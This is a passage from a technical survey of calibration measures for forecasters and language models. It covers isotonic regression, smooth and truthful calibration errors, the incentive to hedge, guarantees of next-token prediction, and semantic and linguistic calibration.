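If the avoidable loss is large, the provider will want to correct the forecasts. The best correction may differ between users, but the provider can publish only one. This is the problem of omniprediction again, except that the published correction is now compared only with other post-processings of the forecast, which cannot use other details of the case. Gopalan and colleagues prove guarantees of this kind for two methods that practitioners have used for decades.

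Isotonic regression finds the nondecreasing correction with the lowest squared error. The usual algorithm, Pool Adjacent Violators, sorts the cases by forecast and starts with each case's outcome as its corrected value. Whenever one value is at least as high as the next, it merges the two groups of cases and gives every case in them the average outcome. If the forecasts 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, the algorithm merges the middle two and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

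The algorithm uses no information about the users, yet on the sample its result is the best increasing correction for every proper loss at once. Suppose two neighbouring groups have frequencies in the wrong order. An increasing correction that gives them different values must put at least one further from its frequency than necessary, and moving a forecast towards the frequency never increases a proper loss. Some best correction therefore gives both groups the same value, so the algorithm can merge them and still find a best correction. With on the order of 1/ε² cases, ignoring logarithms, the result is also within ε of the best increasing correction on new cases.

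The guarantee depends on the original ranking being right. For the predictor that gives 0.7 to easy answers and 0.8 to hard ones, isotonic regression would merge the two groups and return the base rate for both, which discards all the information in the forecasts.

Uniform-mass binning divides the forecasts into bins with equal numbers of cases, except that a value shared by many cases gets its own bin. It then replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. Choosing the best action for that frequency loses at most ε compared with the best rule that acts when the forecast falls in any of up to r intervals. Such a rule switches between acting and not acting at most 2r times, so at most 2r bins can contain both decisions, and these bins hold only a small share of the cases. In every other bin the rule takes a single action, and choosing the best action for the observed frequency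 does at least as well, apart from sampling error.

The broader guarantee requires more data, on the order of r²/ε⁴ cases. For ε = 0.1 and r = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 10,000 cases, compared with 100 for isotonic regression. With these values, the analysis uses up to 160 bins. Bins can therefore provide a reliable correction even though they don't measure the ECE reliably.

All of these results are for yes-or-no outcomes. Gopalan and colleagues leave open how to define a useful and testable CDL when the number of classes is large.

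### Smooth calibration

The interval error is testable but not stable. In the earlier example, the forecast is 0.501 for a case in which the outcome always occurs and 0.499 for one in which it never does. A constant forecast of 0.5 has no error by any measure. Replacing it with these forecasts raises the interval error to about 0.25 and the CDL to about 0.5, even though no user is worse off than before and a few are better off. The CDL rises so much because the new forecasts contain enough information for perfect decisions, but most users who trust them do not benefit from it. A forecaster could reduce its CDL by removing that information, which is one way such measures can reward hedging.

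Smooth calibration, which Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced, avoids the jump. It multiplies each error by a weight that depends on the forecast, and takes the largest possible value of

average of w(forecast) × (outcome − forecast),

where the weight w lies between −1 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz. The weights at 0.499 and 0.501 can differ by at most 0.002, so the two large errors almost cancel and the smooth calibration error is about 0.0005. If weights could change abruptly, the same formula would give the ECE.

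| Forecasts | True frequencies | U-calibration | CDL | ECE | Interval error | Smooth calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for everything (base rate) | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.7 (overconfident) | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |

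The last three measures in the table agree on the overconfident predictor because its errors are all in the same direction and do not cancel. None of the five measures shows that the base-rate predictor is uninformative.

Smooth calibration suits testing for two reasons. If the forecasts change by δ on average, the smooth calibration error changes by at most 2δ, so rounding has little effect on it. The error is also easy to estimate from a modest sample, because smoothly varying weights can't easily fit chance patterns in the data.

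The smooth calibration error also approximates the distance to calibration, which is the smallest average change to the forecasts that would make the predictor perfectly calibrated. For the forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, this distance is 0.001. A test that uses only forecasts and outcomes cannot determine the distance exactly. In an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu, the forecasts are 0.375 and 0.625, and the outcome occurs half the time after each. In one population, the nearest calibrated predictor always gives 0.5, at a distance of 0.125. In another, the forecasts are exactly right for 80% of the cases. The other 20% are split equally between cases with a forecast of 0.375, where the outcome is certain to occur, and cases with a forecast of 0.625, where it is certain not to. Changing only these forecasts to 0.5 makes the predictor calibrated, so the distance is 0.025. The smooth calibration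 error is the same in both populations. It is within a factor of two of the smallest distance consistent with the data, and the largest such distance is at most four times the square root of the smallest.

Smooth calibration gives weaker guarantees for decisions. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, the smooth calibration error is almost zero, but a user with a threshold of 0.6 loses about as much as they would with a constant forecast, and could have avoided the entire loss. Gopalan and Hu report that a smooth calibration error of ε limits regret for users who add random noise to the forecasts before acting, but often only to the order of √ε. An error of 0.01 might allow a regret of about 0.1.

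Gopalan and colleagues prove a closer relation when both the corrections and the losses vary gradually with the forecast. Under this restriction, the CDL is at most six times the smooth calibration error and at least half the square of that error. But the restriction excludes every user with a sharp threshold, including many whose loss varies gradually with their action. For example, a user might choose a number and lose the absolute difference between it and the outcome. This loss varies gradually with the number, but the best choice is 0 when the forecast is below 1/2 and 1 when it is above, so the loss jumps when the forecast crosses 1/2.

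## Whether calibration measures reward honest forecasts or hedged ones

Someone who grades a forecaster on calibration has only a sample of forecasts and outcomes. In a sample, chance makes even the true probabilities look slightly miscalibrated, and a forecaster can often reduce this apparent error by hiding some of what they know.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with T independent events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The forecaster knows all of these probabilities. If they report them, no two forecasts are the same, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and differs from it by at least 1/3. The ECE is therefore at least 1/3. If the forecaster says 0.5 every time, all the events are grouped together, and the ECE is the gap between 0.5 and the overall frequency, which is of order 1/√T.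 With 10,000 events, the ECE is about 0.48 for the honest forecaster and about 0.004 for one who always says 0.5. Even a forecaster who always says 0.51, which is miscalibrated, has an ECE of only about 0.01.

Binning reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With T cases and m bins, each bin holds only T/m cases, so an honest forecaster's error is of order √(m/T). A forecaster who always says 1/2 puts every case in one bin and has an error of order 1/√T. With 10,000 cases and 100 bins, the honest forecaster's error is roughly ten times as large.

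The effect appears even when a predictor uses only two values. On a sample of 100 answers from the worked example, the expected ECE is about 0.043 for the true predictor and 0.039 for the base-rate predictor.

Hartline and colleagues prove that a forecaster can replace every forecast in a list with the list's average without risking a worse score on any of the standard calibration measures. Whatever the outcomes, the change never raises the expected calibration error (ECE), the binned ECE, the smooth calibration error or the smallest distance to calibration consistent with the data. For the ECE, this is because a constant forecast leaves only one gap, between the average forecast and the overall frequency of the event. With several groups of forecasts, the positive and negative gaps would average out to that same number, but the ECE ignores their signs, so it is at least as large.

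### Complete, sound and truthful measures

A calibration measure is complete if its expected value tends to zero for every calibrated predictor as the sample grows. It is sound if its expected value stays above some positive number for every miscalibrated predictor. The ECE without binning is not complete, because in the first example the honest forecaster is calibrated but the ECE never falls below 1/3.

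In 2024, Nika Haghtalab and colleagues proposed that a measure should also be truthful, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimises its expected value by reporting them. Squared error is truthful because it is a proper scoring rule. It is not complete, because the true predictor's squared error in the worked example stays at 0.15 however many answers the sample contains.

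The smooth calibration error is complete and sound but not truthful, because a forecaster can sometimes lower the expected error by hedging. Hartline and colleagues show this with two events whose true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The expected smooth calibration error is 0.234 for a forecaster who reports those probabilities and 0.188 for one who reports 0.5 for both events.

### Repairing earlier errors

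A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can also use later forecasts to cancel earlier bad luck. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in three equal blocks: fair coin tosses, then events certain not to happen, then events certain to happen. Suppose each block has 100 rounds and 54 of the tosses come up heads. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for every toss, which leaves a gap of 0.04 on a third of the rounds and an ECE of about 0.013. A dishonest one also says 0.5 in eight of the rounds where they know that nothing will happen. The event then happens in 54 of the 108 rounds where the forecast is 0.5, so the ECE is zero.

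Haghtalab and colleagues address this by computing the smooth calibration error on a random subset of the rounds and averaging over all subsets. A forecaster who cannot know which rounds will count cannot reliably cancel the errors in them. An honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable.

### Hedging

The smooth calibration error gives only weak guarantees to people who act on forecasts. The U-calibration error gives stronger ones, since it is the largest regret any user has for trusting the forecasts instead of the base rate. But Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, find two reasons why the U-calibration error is not truthful, and computing it on a random subset of the forecasts removes neither.

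First, the measure rewards hedging. Suppose 500 events have a probability of 0.2 and another 500 have a probability of 0.8. By chance, 110 of the first 500 events might occur instead of the expected 100. A user with a threshold just above 0.2 did not act on these events, but would have done slightly better by acting every time, as they would have if they had relied on the base rate of about 0.5. With honest forecasts, chance leaves some user with a little regret about three times out of four, and the expected total regret over T events is of order √T.

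Now suppose the forecaster reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. A user can have regret about the first group only if more than 200 of its events occur, which is about 11 standard deviations above the expected number. The same margin applies to the second group, so the U-calibration error is almost certain to be zero.

The hedged forecasts still harm users. Suppose each forecast is the probability that a model's answer is right, and take the earlier user, who loses 3 by acting on a wrong answer and 1 by checking. With the honest forecasts, this user acts when the forecast is 0.8 and checks when it is 0.2, losing 0.80 on average. With the hedged forecasts, they check every answer and lose 1.00. The U-calibration error does not include the extra 0.20, because the base rate would also have led them to check every answer.

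Honest forecasts minimise each user's expected loss, but the U-calibration error is the largest regret of any user, calculated after the outcomes are known. Chance often leaves some user with a small regret even when the forecasts are honest. A forecaster can reduce that regret by moving every forecast away from the true probability, though this harms other users whose regret does not determine the error.

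### Why no measure can protect every user and stay truthful

The second reason is discontinuity. A user with a threshold may switch actions when the forecast changes very slightly, so the U-calibration error can jump. Qiao and Zhao show how an adversary who sets the true probabilities could exploit this:

1. The first event has a probability of 1/2.
2. After an event occurs, the adversary raises the next probability slightly. After an event fails to occur, the adversary lowers it.
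3. Each change is half the size of the previous one.

The later changes add up to less than any single earlier one, so they can never reverse it. Every event that occurred therefore had a probability below the final value, and every event that did not occur had a probability above it. If the forecaster is honest, a user whose threshold is this final value makes the wrong choice in every round, so the total U-calibration error grows in proportion to T. A forecaster who says 1/2 every time is wrong by only a tiny amount and has a total error of order √T, as with coin tosses.

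The same construction works against any measure that is both complete and decision-theoretic. Decision-theoretic here means that the measure is never less than some fixed fraction of the U-calibration error, so the honest forecaster's total error must grow in proportion to T. The adversary can make the changes so small that the outcomes are practically indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. Under a complete measure, someone who says 1/2 about fair coin tosses has a total error that grows more slowly than T. The dishonest forecaster therefore scores far better in a long sequence, so no such measure can be even approximately truthful in this worst case.

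### Step calibration

Qiao and Zhao's alternative to U-calibration is the step calibration error, the largest value, over all cut-offs a, of

|total of (outcome − forecast) over the rounds with a forecast of at most a|.

The step calibration error is a total rather than an average, but is otherwise within a factor of two of the interval error described in the previous section, because any interval is the difference between two such ranges. The U-calibration error is at most eight times the step calibration error, so if the step calibration error is small, no user has much regret. A forecaster can keep the total to the order of √(T log T), even against an adversary.

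Step calibration removes the reward for hedging because it compares the outcomes with the forecasts, not with the base rate. In the example with 1,000 events, someone who reports 0.4 for the events with a probability of 0.2 has a step calibration error of about 100, while the honest forecaster's error is on the order of 10.

Forecasters could still repair earlier errors, and the adversary could exploit discontinuity. Qiao and Zhao prevent the repairs by averaging over random subsets of rounds, as Haghtalab and colleagues did, and address discontinuity by limiting the adversary's precision. In their smoothed setting, nature draws each true probability at random, for example from an interval of width c, and then shows it to the forecaster. The adversary can choose the interval but not the exact probability, so the halving construction fails.

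The proof compares the honest forecaster with the best dishonest one. When the outcomes are uncertain enough, even a dishonest forecaster has a total error of at least order √T, because they cannot cancel chance errors in a subset they do not know. For the honest forecaster, the errors below any one cut-off add up like a random walk, which also reaches about √T. The noise keeps the true probabilities from crowding together, so checking a limited grid of cut-offs is enough. The honest forecaster's error is at most of order √log(1/c) times the lowest possible error, plus a term that grows only with powers of log(T/c). With c = 0.01, the square root is about 2. If the outcomes are independent, the honest forecaster's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible error, even without noise.

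U-calibration remains far from truthful under the same two changes, because an honest forecaster's error can still be of order T^(1/3) when a hedging forecaster's error is almost zero.

### An exactly truthful measure

Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcome and the outcomes are independent. Hartline and colleagues achieve it with the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB):

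1. Choose a boundary between 0 and 1 at random, and divide the cases into those with forecasts below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, add up (forecast − outcome), divide by the total number of cases T, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares, and average over all possible boundaries.

To see why this is truthful, fix the forecasts and the boundary. In each bin, the sum of (forecast − outcome) has a fixed part, which is the sum of (forecast − true probability), and a random part with an average of zero. The expected square is the square of the fixed part plus the variance of the random part. For independent outcomes, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, and an outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). Adding the two bins therefore gives the same total variance however the forecaster has distributed the cases between them. The result is

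expected ATB = ATB with true probabilities in place of outcomes + (1/T²) × sum of p(1 − p) over all cases.

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and honesty reduces the first to zero.

A squared version of the usual binned error fails because it also divides by the number of cases in each bin. Every occupied bin then contributes a similar amount of noise, whatever its size, so a forecaster can reduce the total by using fewer bins. ATB removes this incentive because it divides by T, which is the same for every bin. Any other way of forming the bins is also truthful if it depends only on the forecasts, but some aren't sound. With a single bin, for example, errors in opposite directions cancel.

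ATB is complete and sound. Hartline and colleagues prove that it is at most six times the smooth calibration error and at least two ninths of that error's square. It is easy to compute by sorting the forecasts, and estimating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. But as with smooth calibration, a low value does not rule out large avoidable losses for users with sharp thresholds. In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501, ATB is about 0.00025, although some users could avoid a loss of almost one half.

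Lu and colleagues extend the method to forecasts over many classes. It carries over directly to classwise and full calibration. Confidence calibration needs a correction because the forecaster also chooses which label to rank first, and can sometimes lower the expected error by choosing one that is not the most likely. Adding the fraction of wrong labels, divided by T, to the measure makes it truthful again.

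The proof for ATB fails when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, because later forecasts, and therefore the bins, can then depend on earlier outcomes. Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure is exactly truthful in that setting, even if the outcomes are independent. Suppose that a forecaster predicts heads on n fair coin tosses, then predicts n events that are certain to occur. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every toss comes up tails. An honest record would then contain n forecasts of 1/2 for heads that were all followed by tails, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster instead keeps saying 1/2 during the certain events, exactly half of the forecasts of 1/2 are for events that occur, and the record looks perfectly calibrated. When n is large, a complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the rounds must give the second record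 a lower error. Someone who lies only in this situation therefore has a lower expected error than someone who never lies. A longer argument covers measures that depend on the order.

This incentive to lie can be extremely small because it depends on such an unlikely event. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure from the smooth calibration error by subtracting an allowance for chance, replacing negative results with zero, and adding a small multiple of the squared error. Under this measure, the ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest possible expected error approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as T grows. The much larger conflict that Qiao and Zhao found therefore comes from trying to protect users with sharp thresholds, not from completeness and soundness alone.

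### Honest but not necessarily informative

Lu and colleagues prove that if one calibrated predictor is at least as useful as another for every decision, a truthful measure never gives it a higher expected error. The better-informed forecaster could imitate the other by adding noise to their forecasts, but that would be misreporting, which cannot lower the expected error under a truthful measure.

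Lu and colleagues also tested whether this makes rankings more stable. They fine-tuned nine image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared versions saved at different stages of training. With the usual confidence-based error, changing the number of bins from 5 to 2,000 could reverse the relation between accuracy and measured calibration. With the truthful errors, more accurate versions also had lower calibration error, whatever the number of bins. All the classifiers had first been recalibrated, and Lu and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for predictors that are far from calibrated, such as language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

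The advantage of being informative is still very small. Hartline and colleagues show that a calibrated predictor's expected ATB on randomly drawn cases equals its squared error divided by T. In the worked example, the expected ATB is 0.24/T for the base-rate predictor and 0.15/T for the true predictor.

| Predictor | Squared error | Expected ATB, 100 answers | Expected ATB, 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
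| Base-rate | 0.24 | 0.0024 | 0.000024 |
| True | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.000015 |
| Overconfident | 0.234 | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The true predictor's advantage in squared error is 0.09 at any sample size. Its advantage in ATB is 0.09/T, which is 0.0009 with 100 answers and 0.000009 with 10,000. The ATB advantage exists only because the share of easy questions varies from sample to sample. If exactly half of the questions in a sample are easy, the base rate of 0.6 equals the average true probability, and both predictors have an expected ATB of 0.15/T.

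More data does not make the difference in ATB easier to see, because the gap of 0.09/T is smaller at any sample size than the standard deviation of the base-rate predictor's ATB between samples, which is about 0.34/T. With squared error, by contrast, the gap stays the same while the random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a large enough sample shows clearly which predictor is better.

Every other complete calibration measure has the same limitation, because it must give any calibrated predictor an expected value that tends to zero. The base-rate predictor and the true predictor are both calibrated, so the difference between their expected values also tends to zero. Squared error can reward sharpness because it maintains a gap between the two. But it therefore gives at least one calibrated predictor an error that does not tend to zero, so it is not a calibration measure.

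Multiplying ATB by T does not help either. The expected gap stays at 0.09, but the rescaled measure is no longer complete. Its random variation also grows by a factor of T, so the predictors are no easier to tell apart.

### Training on a calibration measure alone

Training a model only to minimise the ECE or the smooth calibration error does not reward it for distinguishing between cases. Replacing all of its forecasts with their average never increases the error on the training sample, and forecasting the sample's base rate for every case reduces that error to zero.

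Training on ATB is better in principle, since only the true probabilities minimize expected error. But the reward for learning them is so small that slight miscalibration can outweigh it. Suppose a model distinguishes easy answers from hard ones perfectly but overstates every probability by 0.004, predicting 0.904 and 0.304 instead of 0.9 and 0.3. With 10,000 answers, its expected ATB is about 0.000026, which is worse than the base-rate predictor's 0.000024. The model's squared error is still almost exactly 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the base-rate predictor.

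Training therefore needs a proper score, such as squared error or the logarithmic score, to make the model informative. A calibration measure can then be used as a separate check or, in line with Gneiting and colleagues' advice, as a constraint.

A developer can also combine a calibration measure with a proper score in a single objective, but the weight on the proper score matters. In Gokul and colleagues' measure, the weight on squared error must shrink towards zero as the number of cases, T, grows, to preserve completeness. One weight they allow is T^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 cases and would give the true predictor an advantage of about 0.009 over the base-rate predictor. This is a thousand times its advantage in ATB, but it also disappears as T grows. With a fixed weight, the reward for sharpness remains. Adding squared error to ATB with a fixed weight also preserves truthfulness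 when the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all the forecasts in advance, because the true probabilities minimise both parts. The sum is not complete, but a training objective does not need to be complete.

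## What next-token training guarantees about generated text

Developers first train a language model with a proper score. Given the start of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss is the logarithmic score of those probabilities. Users, however, act on whole answers, and small errors in single-token forecasts might add up over a long passage. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this training also makes the model's longer passages hard to distinguish from real documents.

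### A model as a distribution over documents

Multiplying a model's probabilities for each token in turn gives its probability for the whole document. If q denotes the model's probabilities and a document has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the next-token loss is the average over training documents of

−(1/n) × [log q(x₁) + log q(x₂ given x₁) + … + log q(xₙ given all earlier tokens)].

The sum in brackets is the logarithm of the whole document's probability. Minimising the next-token loss therefore means making the training documents as probable as possible, and only a model that matches their distribution exactly reaches the minimum.

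An exact match can be impossible for any practical model. Cao and Vempala give the example of a document beginning "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Its author could have chosen the primes first and multiplied them, but a model that continues the text has to factor the number. They therefore require only that the generated text pass a class of tests, as in outcome indistinguishability. Here the case is a prefix (the beginning of a document), and the outcome is the text that follows.

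A next-k-token distinguisher reads a prefix from a real document and the k tokens after it, and outputs 1 or 0. Its advantage is the average, over all positions in the documents, of

probability of a 1 when the model writes the k tokens − probability of a 1 when they come from the document.

Suppose a distinguisher outputs 1 if the next ten tokens contain a grammatical mistake. If it outputs 1 for 30% of generated passages and 10% of real ones, its advantage is 0.2. A model is ε-indistinguishable from the training distribution if no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε in either direction.

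### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read one token at a time and carry information forward in a fixed set of nodes. It does not cover transformers, the architecture of most current language models. One first chooses the window k, the tolerance ε, and limits on the distinguishers, which are also RNNs: at most ℓ nodes and at most τ steps of computation per token. The training procedure is then as follows:

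1. Pick a starting size for the model at random from a range that depends on k, ε and the size of the vocabulary.
2. Find the RNN of that size with the lowest next-token loss.
3. Do the same for a slightly larger size.
4. If the larger model's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k, keep the smaller model. Otherwise, continue to the next size.

The resulting model is ε-indistinguishable from the training distribution for every distinguisher within the limits. With probability at least 0.9, the procedure needs only two model sizes. For a fixed vocabulary, the model has at most on the order of k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴ nodes, regardless of document length.

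Cao and Vempala call this approximate minimisation because the loss only has to reach a point where a slightly larger model would barely improve it. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best possible RNN at each size. It also uses the loss over the whole distribution of documents, and how much data a real training run would need is an open question.

The constants in the proof are very large. With a vocabulary of two symbols, a window of ten, a tolerance of 0.1 and distinguishers with up to 1,000 nodes, the smallest model the procedure might try has about 130 billion nodes, and the number of steps it may take per token has more than 13,000 digits. Cao and Vempala think that very long running times are unavoidable for some texts, because a small distinguisher can check a proposed factorisation but nobody knows an efficient way to find one. The theorem helps to explain why next-token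 training produces coherent passages, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of any existing model's text.

### How a successful test would lower the loss

The proof shows that anyone with a successful distinguisher could use it to improve the model. In the grammar example, we can multiply the probability of every passage with a mistake by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The share of generated passages with mistakes falls from 30% to 26%. Real passages rarely contain mistakes, so most of them become more probable, and the loss falls by about 0.0036 per token. In general, a distinguisher with advantage α can be used to reduce the loss per token by at least α²/(4k), which is 0.001 here.

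Neighbouring windows overlap, so one can't reweight all of them at once. Cao and Vempala divide each document into consecutive blocks of k tokens and reweight those. The first block can start at any of k positions, and they choose the one that gives the distinguisher the largest advantage.

They then show that an RNN only slightly larger than the original can make this correction. It computes each new probability by running through every possible continuation of k tokens, reusing the same nodes for each. This keeps the network small but makes it extremely slow.

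If a distinguisher has an advantage above ε against the best model of some size, then a slightly larger model must exist whose loss is lower by more than ε²/4k. So if the best larger model lowers the loss by less than that, we can rule out such a distinguisher without searching for one.

The procedure is likely to stop at once because its starting size is random. Guessing every token with equal probability gives a loss of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and the loss can never be negative, so only a limited number of sizes can be followed by a drop of ε²/4k or more. The starting range contains ten times that many sizes.

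### What someone who acts on the text can rely on

Suppose the user from the worked example, whose losses run from 0 to 3, reads a prompt and an answer of up to k tokens before acting or checking. If a small enough RNN can compute the user's loss from the prompt and the answer, then the theorem covers distinguishers such as "the loss is above 1". The user's average loss on generated text therefore differs from the average on real text by at most 3ε. With ε = 0.01, a rule with an average loss of 0.65 on the training documents has an average loss of at most 0.68 on the model's output.

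The same holds for every other decision rule that meets this condition, so the rule that works best on real documents is within 6ε of the best rule for generated text. This resembles the guarantee of decision calibration, with training documents in place of real outcomes.

The condition is strict, because the RNN must be able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It can do this for some mathematics. If a small RNN can check the derivations in the training documents and all of them are correct, almost all of the model's derivations will be correct too. But no test can distinguish a wrong birthday from the right one unless it has the right one stored.

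The advantage is also an average over all positions in the documents. If one kind of prompt makes up 1% of positions, it contributes at most 0.01 to any advantage. With ε = 0.01, the model could fail on every such prompt and still satisfy the theorem.

The uninformative model that corresponds to the base-rate predictor draws every token from the overall frequencies in the training documents. It fails if any distinguisher can recognise a grammatical sentence.

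These distinguishers receive only text and are smaller than the model, so they generally cannot compute its probabilities, and passing their tests does not show that those probabilities are calibrated. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an algorithm whose tests can also use the forecast probabilities. The algorithm works on any sequence, even one an adversary chooses, and does not assume that training finds the best model. In the paper's simplest language example, the tests are weighted sums of features of the preceding text, and the average gap after T tokens is at most of order 1/√T. But each test checks only one token at a time, and ordinary training does not use this algorithm.

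### Errors that come from the documents

The theorem compares generated text with the training documents, not with the truth. If a tenth of the documents on some topic repeat a misconception, text from a model that repeats it equally often is harder to distinguish from those documents than text from a model that always corrects it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists such copied errors among the causes of false statements by base models, which have had only this first stage of training.

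They also show that base models make errors even when the documents contain none. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a standard estimate of how often unseen facts will come up. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then its output would no longer match the documents and its next-token loss would rise.

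The bound assumes a weak form of calibration: the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability must, taken together, be as frequent in its output as in the documents. If the two frequencies differ, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, so training should remove the difference. A model that gives every response the same probability meets this condition, although it has learned nothing about language.

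### Calibration over answers

A stronger form of calibration concerns what an answer means. A model might answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one of these strings is not its confidence in Paris. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers to each question and group those with the same meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if this number satisfies confidence calibration.

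People deciding whether to act on an answer or check it can then rely on the number. But the answer they act on must be the most common of many sampled answers, because a single sample may be a less common one.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain such calibration with another argument about easy improvements. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on questions where its most common answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every string that expresses that answer would reduce the loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can reduce its loss.

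The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. To make this particular improvement, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so before writing anything it needs an estimate of how its answers will be distributed. The explanation therefore predicts calibration when a base model answers directly, but not when it reasons at length before answering.

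They tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia, factual questions and mathematics, with models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and larger or more accurate ones were no better calibrated than others. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many of the samples disagreed with it. They also trained a small add-on to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions it predicted best were also the best calibrated.

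This calibration also depends on the training documents. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer in the documents is often false. A model can assign high probability to a wrong answer because many people have written it.

### After fine-tuning

Developers usually go on to train a base model with human preferences or other rewards. This training no longer minimises the loss on the original documents, so neither explanation applies. Some of the change is deliberate. Kalai and colleagues note that later training removes some misconceptions. But the training also makes the output less like human writing. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that each successive stage makes a model's answers less varied.

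The kind of fine-tuning affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers, a method that still uses the logarithmic score. A version further trained on preferences between pairs of answers was much worse calibrated.

Sampled answers did better in a larger test. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models to science and mathematics questions. In multiple-choice tests, many fine-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it was right. They warn that the ECE can miss this failure, as it does with a base-rate predictor, if the nearly constant confidence happens to match the model's accuracy.

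Results for models that reason before answering differed by developer. Token probabilities collapsed in gpt-oss and Magistral, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were about as well calibrated as their base models or better. But agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated even when fine-tuned models reasoned at length, a setting where Nakkiran and colleagues had often found miscalibration.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong. One of their main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if every confidence is too low. Agreement among samples therefore seems to be a good guide to which answers are more likely to be right. Someone who acts only above a probability of 2/3 also needs that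 probability to be accurate. For a fine-tuned model, this may require post-processing or further training that targets its stated confidence.

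## Linguistic calibration: training a model through its reader's forecasts

Language models often write whole paragraphs, which make many claims and have no single probability attached. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore call a text calibrated if a reader who relies on it makes calibrated forecasts about related questions. They also train a model to write such texts by rewarding it according to the reader's forecasts.

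The motivating example is a doctor who reads a clinical note written by a model. If the model is unsure of the diagnosis, it may still state one confidently, and the doctor may treat the wrong condition. Or it may decline to answer, which gives the doctor no help with the diagnosis. A more useful note would give condition A a 60% chance and name B and C as alternatives.

### From a query to a decision

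The definition follows a chain of events:

1. A user sends the model an open-ended query, such as a request for a clinical note.
2. The model writes a text.
3. The user later faces a question that the text bears on, such as which condition the patient has.
4. From the question and the text, the user forms a probability for each possible answer.
5. The user takes the best response to these probabilities and incurs a loss.

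Band and colleagues call the rule used in step 4 the reader function. It is a predictor like those in the earlier sections, except that each case is a question and a text. A model is linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated. This avoids having to define calibration for free text, because the forecasts cover only the possible answers.

The theorems of Zhao and colleagues imply that the guarantee for users depends on which kind of calibration the reader attains. Full calibration would protect the doctor, but confidence calibration would not if some wrong diagnoses do more harm than others.

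The guarantee also depends on the reader. Suppose a model's texts give some answers an 80% chance of being right, and 80% of them are. A reader who takes the number literally acts on these answers, and both expects and incurs an average loss of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A reader who distrusts machines and treats 80% as 60% checks the answers instead and loses 1. The texts are therefore calibrated only for the first reader.

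### Training the model

Ideally, the reward in training would be based on the user's real loss, but it is hard to trace how a text affected someone's later decisions. Band and colleagues instead use quiz questions with known answers. They took questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and had another language model turn each one into a request for a paragraph on the topic.

The first stage, summary distillation, teaches the model to express confidence at all:

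1. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, writes eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 queries.
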